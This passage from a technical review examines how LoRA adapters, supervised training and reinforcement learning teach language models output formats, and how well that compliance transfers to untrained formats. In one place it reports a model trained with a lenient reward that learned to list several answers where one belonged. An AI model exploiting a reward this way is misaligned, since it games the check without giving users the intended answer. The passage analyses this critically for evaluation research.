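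Log loss is a poor measure of whether a model has learned a format that depends on two or three tokens. Suppose two otherwise identical models give the opening brace probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70. The difference adds about 0.31 to the loss of a reply, or 0.0015 per token if the reply has 200 tokens. The models would look the same on a loss curve, but when sampled, the first would fail at the opening brace 5% of the time and the second 30%.

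The choice of layers to adapt mattered more than the rank. A model's MLP layers, which are separate from its attention layers, process the values at each token position separately and hold most of the parameters. Schulman found that adapting only the attention layers at rank 256 gave worse results than adapting only the MLP layers at rank 128, although both adapters had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters did not improve results further.

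The best learning rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and it changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. The reason lies in the $1/r$ in the LoRA formula. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ matrices of rank one, each made from a column $b_i$ of $B$ and a row $a_i$ of $A$, so the correction is

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BA = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i$$

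All the terms are initialized randomly in the same way, and after the first update they have the same expected value. The correction is $\alpha$ times their average, so its expected size doesn't depend on the number of terms, provided $\alpha$ stays fixed.

Adapters also lost more than full fine-tuning did when the batches were large. By these findings, the supervised run of Yao and colleagues had several disadvantages at once. It adapted only the attention layers, used batches of 256, and had a learning rate of 0.00002, a fifth of what Hugging Face suggests for adapters. Wang and colleagues adapted only two of the matrices in each attention layer, at a learning rate of 0.000005. Neither result is good evidence of what a well-tuned adapter could do with supervised examples. (The clinical study also used a rate of 0.00002, but it adapted the MLP layers and had an easier format to teach.)

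*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) also supports the emphasis on tuning. It compared ordinary LoRA with nine proposed improvements on mathematics, commonsense reasoning, code and instruction following. The methods worked best at different learning rates, but once each had a suitable one, their best scores were within 1 to 2% of one another.

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Schulman explains this by how little information the reward provides. A reward of right or wrong provides at most one bit per reply, so 10,000 problems with 32 replies each provide at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters. A right-or-wrong format reward has the same limit, so 500 prompts with eight replies each, repeated three times, would provide at most 12,000 bits.

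Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further down. Their method, TinyLoRA, relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices in order of size:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

The singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the size of each piece, and the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ give its output and input directions. TinyLoRA takes the two largest pieces of each frozen weight matrix and learns only how to recombine them. It uses fixed random matrices to compute the recombination from a handful of trained numbers, which all layers can share.

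Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5 7B to 91% on GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, and training 120 brought it to 95%. Supervised training with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%. The paper's text gives the untrained score as 76%, but one of its tables, which takes its baselines from another study, lists 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for the smaller 3B version. The gain from 13 parameters could therefore be about 15 points or only about 3, depending on which baseline is right, and some of it may come from changes in how the model formats its answers.

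Morris and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to what each must store. In supervised training, the adapter has to learn incidental wording along with whatever makes the answer correct. Reinforcement learning provides less information, but all of it concerns the reward. In their experiments, supervised training worked best with at least a million trained parameters. Ordinary adapters have well over a million. Khaybullina's rank-16 adapter, for example, had 21 million.

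The paper suggests that the model already knows how to solve the problems and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. If so, the result supports the selection view. But the study measured correct answers to mathematics problems, not format compliance. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, so the figure of 13 parameters does not apply to models in general.

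### A task on which adapters fell short

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* that low-rank adapters can't learn some things at any practical rank. Their models had to hold conversations that followed a flowchart. In the travel-booking task, for example, the agent asks for preferences, checks whether it has enough information, presents options, negotiates, and either confirms the booking or ends the conversation some other way. This flowchart has 14 steps and 86 possible routes without loops.

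Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,912 training conversations that followed the flowchart. The trained model never saw the flowchart, so it had to infer the rules from the conversations. The team fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B and also trained adapters of ranks 16, 32, 64 and 128 on all the attention and MLP matrices. Each version held 200 conversations with a simulated customer, and Claude graded them from 1 to 5.

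| Training | Task success | Conversations that reached an end |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 | 2.50 | 95.5% |
| Rank 32 | 2.54 | 99.0% |
| Rank 64 | 2.44 | 96.5% |
| Rank 128 | 2.10 | 97.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 4.11 | 100% |

The adapted models could keep a conversation going and finish it, but they skipped decisions, left out required information or ended too early. Raising the rank didn't help. The team repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model on Zoom technical support and a 55-step insurance claims procedure. On the Zoom task, the rank-128 adapter scored 4.14 and full fine-tuning scored 4.50. On insurance claims, the scores were 2.10 and 4.47.

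The size of the gap depends on the judge. When GPT-4.1 graded the travel conversations by the same criteria, the adapters scored between 3.10 and 3.69 and full fine-tuning scored 4.32. The ranking was the same as with Claude as the judge, but a model that had looked like a failure now looked mediocre. Dennis and colleagues think that GPT-4.1 gave more weight to whether the agent went through the expected stages, while Claude penalized contradictory or invented content.

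Undertraining, at least in the usual sense, doesn't explain the result, because the rank-32 adapter reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning on conversations outside the training set (0.81 per token, compared with 0.89). The adapter behaved worse even though it predicted the text better, which is a strong reason to test a format fix by running a checker on sampled outputs instead of relying on the loss.

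#### The singular-value analysis

To explain the failure, Dennis and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and decomposed the difference, $\Delta W$, into its singular values. They then calculated how much of the change the largest $r$ pieces contain:

$$E(r) = \frac{\sum_{i \le r} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

No matrix of rank $r$ is closer to $\Delta W$ than the sum of its $r$ largest pieces, by a standard theorem of linear algebra. On average, the 128 largest pieces contained 42.5% of the change for travel booking, 50.8% for Zoom support and 43.0% for insurance. The share was lower in most of the MLP matrices. Dennis and colleagues conclude that a rank-128 adapter lacks the capacity for the task, whatever the learning rate or optimizer.

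The calculation supports only the narrower conclusion that no rank-128 adapter can copy this particular update. An adapter doesn't need to copy it, since many different updates can produce the same behavior. Suppose all the inputs a layer receives during the task lie in a $k$-dimensional space, and let $P$ be the projection onto that space. Then $\Delta W P$ has the same effect on those inputs as $\Delta W$, but its rank is at most $k$. The rest of $\Delta W$ could have any rank without affecting the task. Full fine-tuning may make such extra changes because nothing in its loss favors a low rank.

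The analysis also lacks a comparison with an easy task. If full fine-tuning on a fixed JSON schema produced an update of equally high rank, the rank could not explain why adapters fail at procedures. This is a real possibility, because *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different singular-value structure. Full fine-tuning may therefore produce updates unlike LoRA's even on easy tasks. A more direct test would be to reduce the travel-booking update to rank 128 and see how the resulting model behaves.

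The low loss also counts against the capacity argument. In Schulman's experiments, an adapter that ran out of capacity had a higher loss than full fine-tuning. Here the adapter had a lower loss, both overall and in the last four turns of the conversations, where the model most needs to keep track of what has happened. Limited capacity is therefore not the obvious explanation for what went wrong with what the adapter learned.

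#### The training settings

Dennis and colleagues used one learning rate for the adapters, 0.0002, and one for full fine-tuning, 0.00002. They argue that another rate would not have helped, because the adapter's held-out loss had already reached its minimum and started to rise. But they observed that minimum at only one learning rate, and their own results show that loss poorly predicts behavior on this task.

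*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows that such a choice can put adapters at a disadvantage. It started from the same two learning rates on a different task, classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. LoRA scored 3.4 points lower than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning lost 0.2 points. A gap of that size wouldn't account for the travel-booking result, but it could be larger in a conversation, which involves many decisions where a classifier makes one per input.

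The scaling constant may explain why higher ranks did worse. Dennis and colleagues set $\alpha$ to twice the rank, so $\alpha/r$ is always 2 and the correction is $2BA$, which grows with the rank because it is a sum of $r$ terms rather than an average. At the start of training, the rank-128 adapter should have changed the model about eight times as fast as the rank-16 adapter. Schulman notes that a larger $\alpha$ calls for a lower learning rate, but Dennis and colleagues used the same rate for every rank. The scaling constant can't explain the poor score at rank 16, where $\alpha$ was 32, the value Schulman used.

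It is also unclear which version of each adapter the judges graded. The paper describes choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss for full fine-tuning, but it mentions no such choice for the adapters, only that training ran for 20 epochs (passes through the data). The rank-32 adapter's held-out loss was lowest after 3 epochs and was rising by the sixth. If the judges graded adapters from the end of training, those adapters may have been badly overfitted.

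The practical finding holds despite these objections. With common settings, adapters were worse than full fine-tuning on three procedures, at two model sizes and under two judges. This does not show that every low-rank update would fail. Testing that claim would require several learning rates at each rank, a fixed $\alpha$ and the same rule for choosing checkpoints.

### Which constraints the results cover

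There is good evidence that small adapters can learn the clinical labels and the financial JSON. Both formats are fixed, so the model can predict the next structural token from the prompt and the text just before it. Name tagging is only slightly harder, because the model has to keep track of which tag is open.

The changing constraints in *Verifiable Format Control* are a different case. A word limit or a required keyword applies to a single reply, but the model has to read the prompt to know which rule to follow. Adapters learned this only partly, and it isn't clear whether their rank was a factor, because the learning rates were so low and so few matrices were adapted.

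Whether a caption meets its length limit depends on what the model has written since the last break. A rank-16 adapter met the limit 99.8% of the time after reinforcement learning, so low-rank adapters can learn at least some rules that depend on earlier text. However, the count in a caption is short and simple, and a model can stay within the limit without counting exactly.

The flowcharts require a model to keep track of a whole conversation, up to 39 turns in the insurance task, and follow rules that do not appear in any prompt. They are also not format constraints as this reference defines them, because no program checked whether replies were acceptable. The study is therefore weak evidence against using an adapter to produce valid JSON. It is more relevant to an agent that must choose which form to fill in next based on earlier answers.

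A developer can often separate these two jobs by having ordinary code track the current step and put the matching schema in the prompt. The adapter then only has to produce output that fits the schema. Dennis and colleagues trained the whole procedure into a small model to avoid the overhead of this outside control, and full fine-tuning was clearly the safer way to do that in their tests.

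## Whether compliance carries over to formats that were not trained

A model trained on one format can become worse at others. Training on many formats also improves compliance with untrained formats, though less than with the trained ones. Most of this evidence comes from full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so applying it to small adapters is an inference.

Suppose a developer trains an adapter with the instruction "Reply with a JSON object that has one field, answer". The easiest test uses the same instruction with new questions. A harder test rewords the instruction, for example as "Give your result as JSON under the key answer". The hardest uses a kind of constraint that was not in training, such as a numbered list or a reply without commas. Renaming the field to "result" is an intermediate case, because training included that kind of constraint but not that field name.

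Small adapters usually reach 97 to 100% compliance on new questions in a fixed format. This doesn't predict how they will do on the harder tests, because a model that always writes the same object can pass this easiest test without using the instruction.

### The same format requested in other words

Before training, prompt wording can greatly affect compliance. *How Small Can You Go?* tested two prompts for the same ten-field JSON object. One included the schema and told the model to analyze the transaction first, while the other gave only the extraction rules. Without an adapter, Llama 3.1 8B produced exactly the ten required fields 97.5% of the time with the longer prompt and 18.1% with the shorter one. In most of its failures with the shorter prompt, it copied the transaction into an eleventh field. For Qwen 3.5 2B, the figures were 75.2% and 0%. After rank-8 training, all 16 pairings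 of model and prompt reached at least 95.6%. Each adapter was tested with the same prompt it was trained on, so the result shows that an adapter can make up for a vague prompt, but not that compliance carries over to a new one.

In *System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 6*, Lai, Wang and Zheng (2025) tested an adapter with a prompt that differed from the training prompt. They trained a rank-8 adapter for Qwen2.5 72B to find figures of speech in Chinese school essays and report them as JSON, using only 50 examples for 24 epochs. On 37,459 test passages, 0.47% of the outputs (about 175) failed to parse when the prompt had the same layout as in training. When the team inserted 20 worked examples before each passage, 1.20% (about 450) failed.

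The increase is surprising because the inserted examples showed correct JSON in the trained format. Lai and colleagues attribute the increase to the mismatch between the new prompt and the training prompt. But the new prompt was also much longer, which could cause errors by itself, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

With the matching prompt, however, the model used 1,024 labels that were not on the list of allowed figures of speech, compared with 428 when the prompt included worked examples. Its score for extracting the parts of each figure was also lower, at 37.07 compared with 39.39. A schema that lists the allowed labels would reject the invented ones, so the matching prompt reduced one kind of format failure and increased another. A developer who counted only parse errors would have chosen the prompt with the worse answers. Rerunning all the tests is therefore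 worthwhile after any change to the prompt, even one that only adds examples.

### Instructions for the reasoning trace

The reasoning models that Kwon and colleagues tested mostly failed to follow format instructions in their reasoning traces, and rewording the request hardly helped. When the prompt named the tags that enclose the trace, three models' compliance barely changed.

The team then tried to improve GPT-OSS-20B with supervised fine-tuning of all the weights, not an adapter. The model first answered prompts that each contained one of six instructions. The team edited the resulting traces to comply and trained the model on the edited versions:

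| Instruction for the trace | Method of editing | Edited traces that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Use only a given language | Rewriting by GPT-4o | 93% |
| Stay under a word limit | Rewriting by GPT-4o, then cutting | 72% |
| End with an exact disclaimer | Fixed rule | 100% |
| Use JSON | Fixed rule | 100% |
| Use only capital letters | Fixed rule | 99% |
| Use no commas | Fixed rule | 100% |

The test had 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense, with the same six types of instruction as in training. It therefore measured compliance on new content but did not include any untrained types of instruction.

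After training on 238 examples, overall compliance rose from 0.11 to 0.27. It rose from 0 to 0.35 for capital letters, from 0 to 0.14 for the disclaimer and from 0 to 0.09 for JSON. Compliance with the language and comma instructions also improved, but compliance with the word limit fell. These figures are rough because each type had only 43 to 56 questions, so the JSON score amounts to about four traces.

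Training on another 715 examples raised overall compliance to 0.44 and compliance with the word limit to 0.38, above its starting level. But the share of correct answers fell from 0.77 before training to 0.73 after the first 238 examples and 0.68 after all 953. Kwon and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting, since the training prompts were quite different from the test questions. Compliance itself may also cause some of the loss, because models have had little training in reasoning in capital letters or inside a JSON string.

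Compliance with the word limit may have improved slowly because more than a quarter of the training traces for it broke their own limits. The later score is also less impressive than it looks, because each limit was set so that about 20% of GPT-OSS-120B's ordinary traces would meet it by chance.

For comparison, telling the six untrained models that a trace had broken the instruction and letting them try again raised compliance by 16.6 points on average. Much of that gain came from second traces short enough to meet the word limit.

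In April 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian reported for the AI evaluation organization METR that a small round of adapter training raised average compliance from 2.9% to 8.8% on a different test set.

### Training on one answer format

Training on one format can suppress others that the model could already produce. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical questions by choosing an option, writing a short answer or giving a ranked list of possible answers. They tested every version on all three formats. It is unclear whether they trained adapters or all the weights.

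The table gives the percentage of questions each version answered correctly. A list counts as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere. Replies count as wrong if the scorer couldn't extract an answer, so the scores are closer to output accuracy than to task accuracy. The last row is for the version whose reward came from a language model judge.

| Training | Multiple choice | Short answer | Ranked list |
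|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 43.2 | 40.0 |
| Supervised, multiple choice | 39.6 | 48.0 | 57.7 |
| Supervised, short answer | 37.7 | 46.6 | 51.2 |
| Supervised, ranked list | 10.7 | 1.2 | 48.9 |
| Reinforcement, multiple choice | 39.3 | 46.3 | 40.1 |
| Reinforcement, short answer | 36.8 | 25.2 | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement, ranked list | 20.5 | 30.4 | 60.9 |

After supervised training on lists, the model wrote lists whatever format the prompt specified, and its short-answer score fell from 43.2% to 1.2%. The template view predicts this failure. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that lists are rare in the model's earlier training, so it came to associate medical knowledge too closely with the list format, but they didn't test this explanation.

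Supervised training on multiple choice carried over much better, with higher scores in all three formats. But the scores don't reflect how much the trained model repeated itself when asked for a list. It wrote 142 items on average, compared with 2.4 before training. A program that expects a handful of diagnoses could not use such a list.

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning is more robust across formats than supervised training. This is true of the list-trained versions, but reinforcement learning on short answers cut the list score from 40.0% to 3.6%. The reward accepted any reply that contained the right answer, so the model learned to give several answers where one belonged, including inside each list item. How well training carried over depended on the method, but also heavily on the trained format and the reward.

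The format of the question can limit transfer too. In *SATQuest*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 7B on logic problems in mathematical notation. The model improved on larger problems in the same notation, but hardly at all when equivalent problems appeared as a story or in DIMACS, a compact notation for logic software. Every version required the same output format, a string of zeros and ones, so the difficulty lay in reading the problem.

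### Training on many formats

Yao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Domain Implicit Format Control for Large Language Model Generation*, trained models to copy a format from a single example. The prompt shows a question with its answer and asks the model to answer a new question in the same way. For example, if the sample answer to an arithmetic problem skips the first step, the reply should skip it too. They used about 37,000 examples with widely varying formats and apparently trained all the weights. A language model scored the results on formats similar to the training data and on different formats from real ChatGPT conversations.

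In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model to follow constraints that a program can check. They apparently trained all the weights. The training covered IFEval's 25 types of constraint and 29 new ones. They tested the model on IFEval and on IFBench, their own collection of 58 held-out constraints.

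In the table, scores are out of 100, and the percentage in parentheses is the share of the shortfall from 100 that training removed:

| Model and task | Trained formats | Unseen formats |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, copying a format | 62 → 91 (76%) | 71 → 86 (52%) |
| 52B model, copying a format | 71 → 93 (76%) | 81 → 90 (47%) |
| Tülu 3 8B, explicit constraints | 81.1 → 92.2 (59%) | 25.5 → 44.6 (26%) |

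In each case, training removed a smaller share of the shortfall on unseen formats than on trained ones, but the improvement was still substantial. The comparisons are imperfect. In the copying task, the models already handled the unseen formats fairly well, perhaps because those formats are common in chat data. IFBench, by contrast, uses deliberately difficult constraints, such as requiring two statements for every question in the reply. Some of the gap between IFEval and IFBench therefore reflects difficulty rather than a failure to transfer.

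Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the numbers inside constraints. In one setting, the maximum number of sentences ranged from 20 to 40 in the training prompts and from 1 to 20 in the test prompts. Compliance was consistently lower than when the two ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better. Evidently, what a model learns about a constraint can depend partly on the values it has seen.

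In another experiment, the team removed one category of constraint from training at a time. Leaving out the category that covers JSON, titles and similar formats barely affected the IFEval score, but this is weak evidence of transfer because the original model already met 94.2% of those constraints.

*FMBench* is closer to the usual small-scale fix because it used low-rank adapters and only 800 training documents. The task is to rearrange a text into a specified markdown layout without changing its content. Each layout specifies its own section levels, kinds of block and line wrapping. The training and test layouts come from the same generator, so the test covers new combinations of familiar elements. Wang, Zhou and Ding trained rank-8 adapters for four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The structure score started between 0.95 and 0.97 and changed by less than 0.01 for every model.

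This doesn't show that the adapters failed to learn markdown. A language model summarizes the output and the reference document, and a program computes the structure score from how similar the summaries are. An unclosed code fence could ruin the displayed page without changing the summary. Wang, Zhou and Ding acknowledge that the score may miss such errors and recommend adding automated checks, such as whether fences are balanced and table columns match.

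### Why varied formats should help

Suppose a training set contains $K$ formats, and format $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the examples. Suppose also that the question gives no clue to the format. At the token where the formats diverge, a model that ignores the instruction can do no better than give each format its overall share as a probability. Its average loss at that token is then

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

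A model that uses the instruction can bring this loss close to zero. With one format, $H$ is zero, so using the instruction has no advantage. With ten equally common formats, $H$ is 2.3, so training pushes the model strongly toward using the instruction. If 95% of the examples share one format and 5% have another, $H$ is only 0.2, so a few unusual examples push the model much less.

If every chemistry question in the training set requires a table and every history question a list, the model can choose the format from the topic rather than from the instruction. Pairing the same question with several formats removes this shortcut.

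Training on varied formats doesn't guarantee that the model learns a general rule, because it could also memorize a separate response to each of the $K$ instructions. But each added format requires another memorized response, while the rule "use the field names in the prompt" stays the same length. Varying field names and numerical limits should be particularly effective, because they have too many possible values to memorize. The box-pushing experiment by Lin and colleagues is consistent with this explanation: training with random names for the moves largely restored success with unfamiliar names.

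Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, separated the effect of format variety from that of more data. They rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false statements, fill-in-the-blank sentences and open questions. They trained all the weights of GLM4 9B and counted a question as consistently solved if the model answered it correctly in all four forms. This measures correct answers across question formats, not compliance with an output format.

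| Training | Solved in all four forms | Training examples, relative to multiple choice only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | none |
| Multiple choice only, with repeats | 12.1% | 1.9 |
| 30% of questions in all four forms, chosen at random | 17.0% | 1.9 |
| All questions in all four forms | 19.6% | 4.0 |

With training sets of equal size, the additional multiple-choice examples had no effect on consistency, while the varied ones raised it by almost five points. But all four forms occurred in training, so this isn't a test of unseen formats. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of reasoning tasks, training on all four forms improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 points, depending on the form of the question.

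### What variety costs

Rewriting every question in four forms quadruples the training set, but Liu and colleagues got much of the benefit by rewriting a random 10% of the questions, which enlarges the set by only 30%. This raised the share solved in all four forms to 16.2%. Accuracy on the original multiple-choice format was slightly lower after training with 30% of the questions rewritten than after the same amount of multiple-choice training (51.6% versus 53.2%).

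The rewriting can also introduce errors. Liu and colleagues used four language models to write, review and arbitrate the new versions. People who checked a sample judged that 91.7% of the rewrites preserved the original answer, so the model may have learned something wrong from roughly one in twelve.

Training on explicit constraints requires a checker for each type and a way to avoid impossible combinations. Pyatkin and colleagues kept a list of conflicting constraints and generated 60,000 to 100,000 prompts for most of their experiments. When prompts had up to five constraints, the best of five models met all of them only 26% of the time, so it would need about four attempts to produce each usable example. Training on these constraints also reduced Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general reply quality, from 33.5 to 21.3.

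A developer who needs only JSON can get variety with much less work by using a script that renames fields, reorders them and removes some, making the same changes in the prompt and the reply. Five hundred examples could then cover dozens of schemas without any new answers. Yao, Ma and colleagues found that even poor human-written answers were useful as format examples, because the model had to copy only their form.

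### A missing skill or too little data

A model may comply poorly with a new format because it can't produce it or because training didn't teach it to use an ability it has. Testing the original model helps distinguish these explanations. If the original model could produce the format and the adapted model can't, the training examples caused the problem. If the original model complies only occasionally, it has the ability but uses it unreliably, and more varied training examples may help. If it never complies in many attempts, it is more likely that the model lacks the skill.

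The medical model trained on lists was clearly damaged by narrow training, since it could write short answers beforehand. GPT-OSS-20B had a different problem. All six reasoning models followed every type of instruction substantially more often in their main responses than in their traces, so they could produce the formats but rarely did so while reasoning. Compliance was still rising when the training data ran out, which suggests there was too little data, although the falling accuracy may limit how much more training is worthwhile.

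Counting is more likely to be a missing skill. After reinforcement learning on a large and varied set of constraints, Tülu's compliance with IFBench's counting constraints rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%, while its compliance with the held-out format constraints rose from 35.2% to 64.3%. Training can still help with difficult constraints. Compliance with constraints on word choice, such as using no word twice, rose from 7.0% to 48.1%.

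For renamed JSON fields, different labels or a switch between lists and prose, narrow training data is the better explanation. These models lacked varied examples rather than more examples, since Liu and colleagues' repeated multiple-choice examples added data without improving consistency. Low rank probably isn't the obstacle, because even a small adapter has far more capacity than a rule for copying field names should need. But none of these studies compared an adapter trained on a single schema with one trained on many, using the same rank and number of examples, so the benefit of variety for small adapters remains an inference.

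## Whether the answers improve or only their form

Training a model on a format often raises its accuracy score, but some of the gain can come from answers that were already right but that the scoring program couldn't read. In the most detailed measurement so far, such answers accounted for about four fifths of the gain on multiple-choice tests. The models in that study had gone through reinforcement learning, and there is much less evidence about small adapters. Training can also improve the answers themselves, particularly when it favors right answers over wrong ones.

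### How a new format raises a score

An extractor that reads only boxed answers misses correct ones written in ordinary sentences, so training a model to box its answers raises its score even if the answers themselves stay the same.

Lyu measured this effect by scoring the same stored outputs with two extractors, one from public evaluation code and one, the fixed extractor, that Lyu wrote to treat both models alike. The fixed extractor accepts an answer in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", on a line of its own, or after "option" or "choice". A reply with none of these counts as wrong.

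Let $h$ be the accuracy according to the public extractor and $f$ the accuracy according to the fixed one, with subscript 0 for the original model and 1 for the trained model. The format gain is the part of the reported gain that the fixed extractor doesn't find:

$$\text{format gain} = (h_1 - h_0) - (f_1 - f_0)$$

Lyu's main example uses 500 questions from the science benchmark ARC-Challenge. With an extractor that reads only boxed answers, the measured accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B rose by 30.6 points after reinforcement learning. The gain on the same outputs was 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. The difference of 20.8 points, or 68% of the original gain, came from format.

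The formula can also be written as

$$\text{format gain} = (f_0 - h_0) - (f_1 - h_1)$$

If the fixed extractor finds every answer that the public one finds, $f - h$ is the share of outputs that are right but that the public extractor can't read. The format gain is the amount by which training reduces this share, so it can't exceed the share in the original model. A developer can calculate this limit before training. In the invented set of 100 outputs from the first section, it is 23 points.

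For a developer whose program reads only the boxed answer, the full 30.6-point gain is a real improvement in output accuracy. It is misleading only as a measure of how many more questions the model can answer.

Even the 9.8 points probably overstate the improvement in the answers. The gain on these 500 questions varied widely with the extractor:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
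| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | The box or a stated answer | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | The box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line "Answer: X" | −1.8 |

The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the original model's replies, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the right letter. In most of these 43, the model had written out the chosen option on its own line, which the fixed extractor doesn't accept. If the 1.0-point gain is more accurate, about 97% of the reported gain came from the change in format. The small loss in the last row occurred because neither of Lyu's prompts included an instruction to write an "Answer:" line.

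### How much of the gain was format

Lyu studied seven pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version trained from it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with no supervised fine-tuning in between. Two of the five base models appeared in two pairs each. Each model answered up to 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks, under one prompt that asked for the answer in a box and another that did not. A percentage of a tiny gain would be meaningless, so the main result includes only cases with a clear gain under the public extractor. The fixed extractor also had to read at least 50% of each model's outputs, and the two percentages could differ by no more than 20 points.

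This left 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, all on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the subject rewarded in training. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The format gain, which is the difference between the two, was therefore 82% of the total, with a 95% interval from 77 to 87%.

The difference came from where the models put their answers. Among outputs whose answer the fixed extractor could read, 26.6% of those from the base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% of those from the trained models. On free-form mathematics questions, both kinds of model used a box at least 96% of the time, and box-reading extractors showed almost no format gain. Asking for the box in the prompt reduced the format share only from 86% to 79%, because the base models often left it out anyway.

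Lyu also replaced the fixed extractor with language models, since the extractor's rules could have produced the result. Two models from the Claude family read 2,720 replies without being shown the right answer or which model had written each reply, and a third settled their disagreements. By their readings, the format share was 77%. The sample was too small to show whether this differs from 82%, and no person checked the replies.

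A gain under the fixed extractor can also come from giving an answer more often. In an early trial with another prompt, the fixed extractor found an answer in 54.8% of the base model's outputs and 75.8% of the trained model's. When it found one, the two models were almost equally accurate:

$$0.548 \times 55.8\% = 30.6\% \qquad 0.758 \times 56.7\% = 43.0\%$$

The 12.4-point gain came almost entirely from the first factor. Lyu doesn't count it as a format gain, because a reply without an answer is more than a formatting problem. But the gain isn't evidence of better reasoning either.

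The result did not hold for a larger model. Between Qwen2.5 32B and a version trained with a different reinforcement learning recipe, the format gain was only 2.1% of the reported gain. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the base model already gave one in 99.2% of its outputs, so training could box few more. The measured gain was 6.4 points with the public extractors and 5.8 with the fixed extractor.

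Most of the comparisons for this pair used the prompt that did not mention a box, and the extractors' agreement on that prompt was partly a coincidence. The box-reading extractors missed nearly all of the base model's answers and most of the trained model's, yet the gains measured with them were about the same size as those measured with the fixed extractor. The pair also differed from the others in both size and training recipe. It shows that format doesn't always account for a large share of the gain, but not that larger models avoid the problem.

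### What this implies for small adapters

Lyu's calculation works unchanged for an adapter because it uses only the outputs from before and after training. The mechanism probably applies too, though this is an inference, because supervised examples that all end in a boxed answer teach a model where to put its answer at least as directly as a reward does.

The 82% figure doesn't generalize, because it depends on the extractor and on how often the original model already used the required format. For a pure format fix, the share could be higher. Lyu's models received rewards for correct answers, so some improvement in the answers was expected. An adapter trained on a model's own replies with the fences removed is much less likely to improve the answers.

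*LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* shows how much an adapter can change the form of an answer. The team trained adapters of ranks 4, 8 and 16 for Qwen2.5 3B and 7B on 270 worked solutions from an engineering course. Each solution had the headings "Solution", "Method" and "Teaching Points". On 54 new questions, adapters of all three ranks raised the share of the 7B model's replies with "Solution" from 9% to 100% and the share with "Method" from 17% to 100%. The share with "Teaching Points" rose from 56% to between 87% and 96%.

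The prompt accounts for some of these gains. The system message asked the model to summarize teaching points, but the paper does not mention a request for the other two headings. Nothing in the prompt as described would have led the original model to write them, and the team did not test a prompt that named them.

The team also measured how closely the replies resembled the reference solutions, mainly using ROUGE-L. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. At rank 16, it rose by 0.076 for the smaller model and 0.087 for the larger one. A model can raise this score by copying the course's layout and phrasing, even if its algebra is wrong.

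The paper's warning about algebra errors in complete-looking derivations is not a finding, because no one graded the derivations. They may have improved, worsened or stayed the same.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, checked whether answers were correct after a short round of adapter training. The 2.6-billion-parameter model was of an unusual type that runs its layers several times for each token. After 300 training steps on an adapter with about 30 million parameters, the share of code replies that a program could parse rose from 72% to 94%, but the share of tasks with at least one correct answer among several sampled replies fell from 70.8% to 68.8%.

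This second measure helps separate ability from reliability. A model that gets a task right in one of several attempts can already solve it. Training that only makes good replies more common will raise the accuracy of a single reply but leave the share of tasks solved at least once roughly unchanged, as the selection view predicts.

However, the test was small. The reported fractions are consistent with 48 tasks, 12 in each of four areas, which would make the overall drop a single task. Scores rose from 0.75 to 0.92 in mathematics but fell from 0.92 to 0.67 in reasoning. Kirin doesn't consider it a strong test, and it could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss.

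### Formatting features and strict scoring

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal values into many separate features, some with a recognizable meaning. According to Lyu's summary, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened formatting features, such as those for the markers around an answer, and most of what carried over from school arithmetic to harder mathematics was also format.

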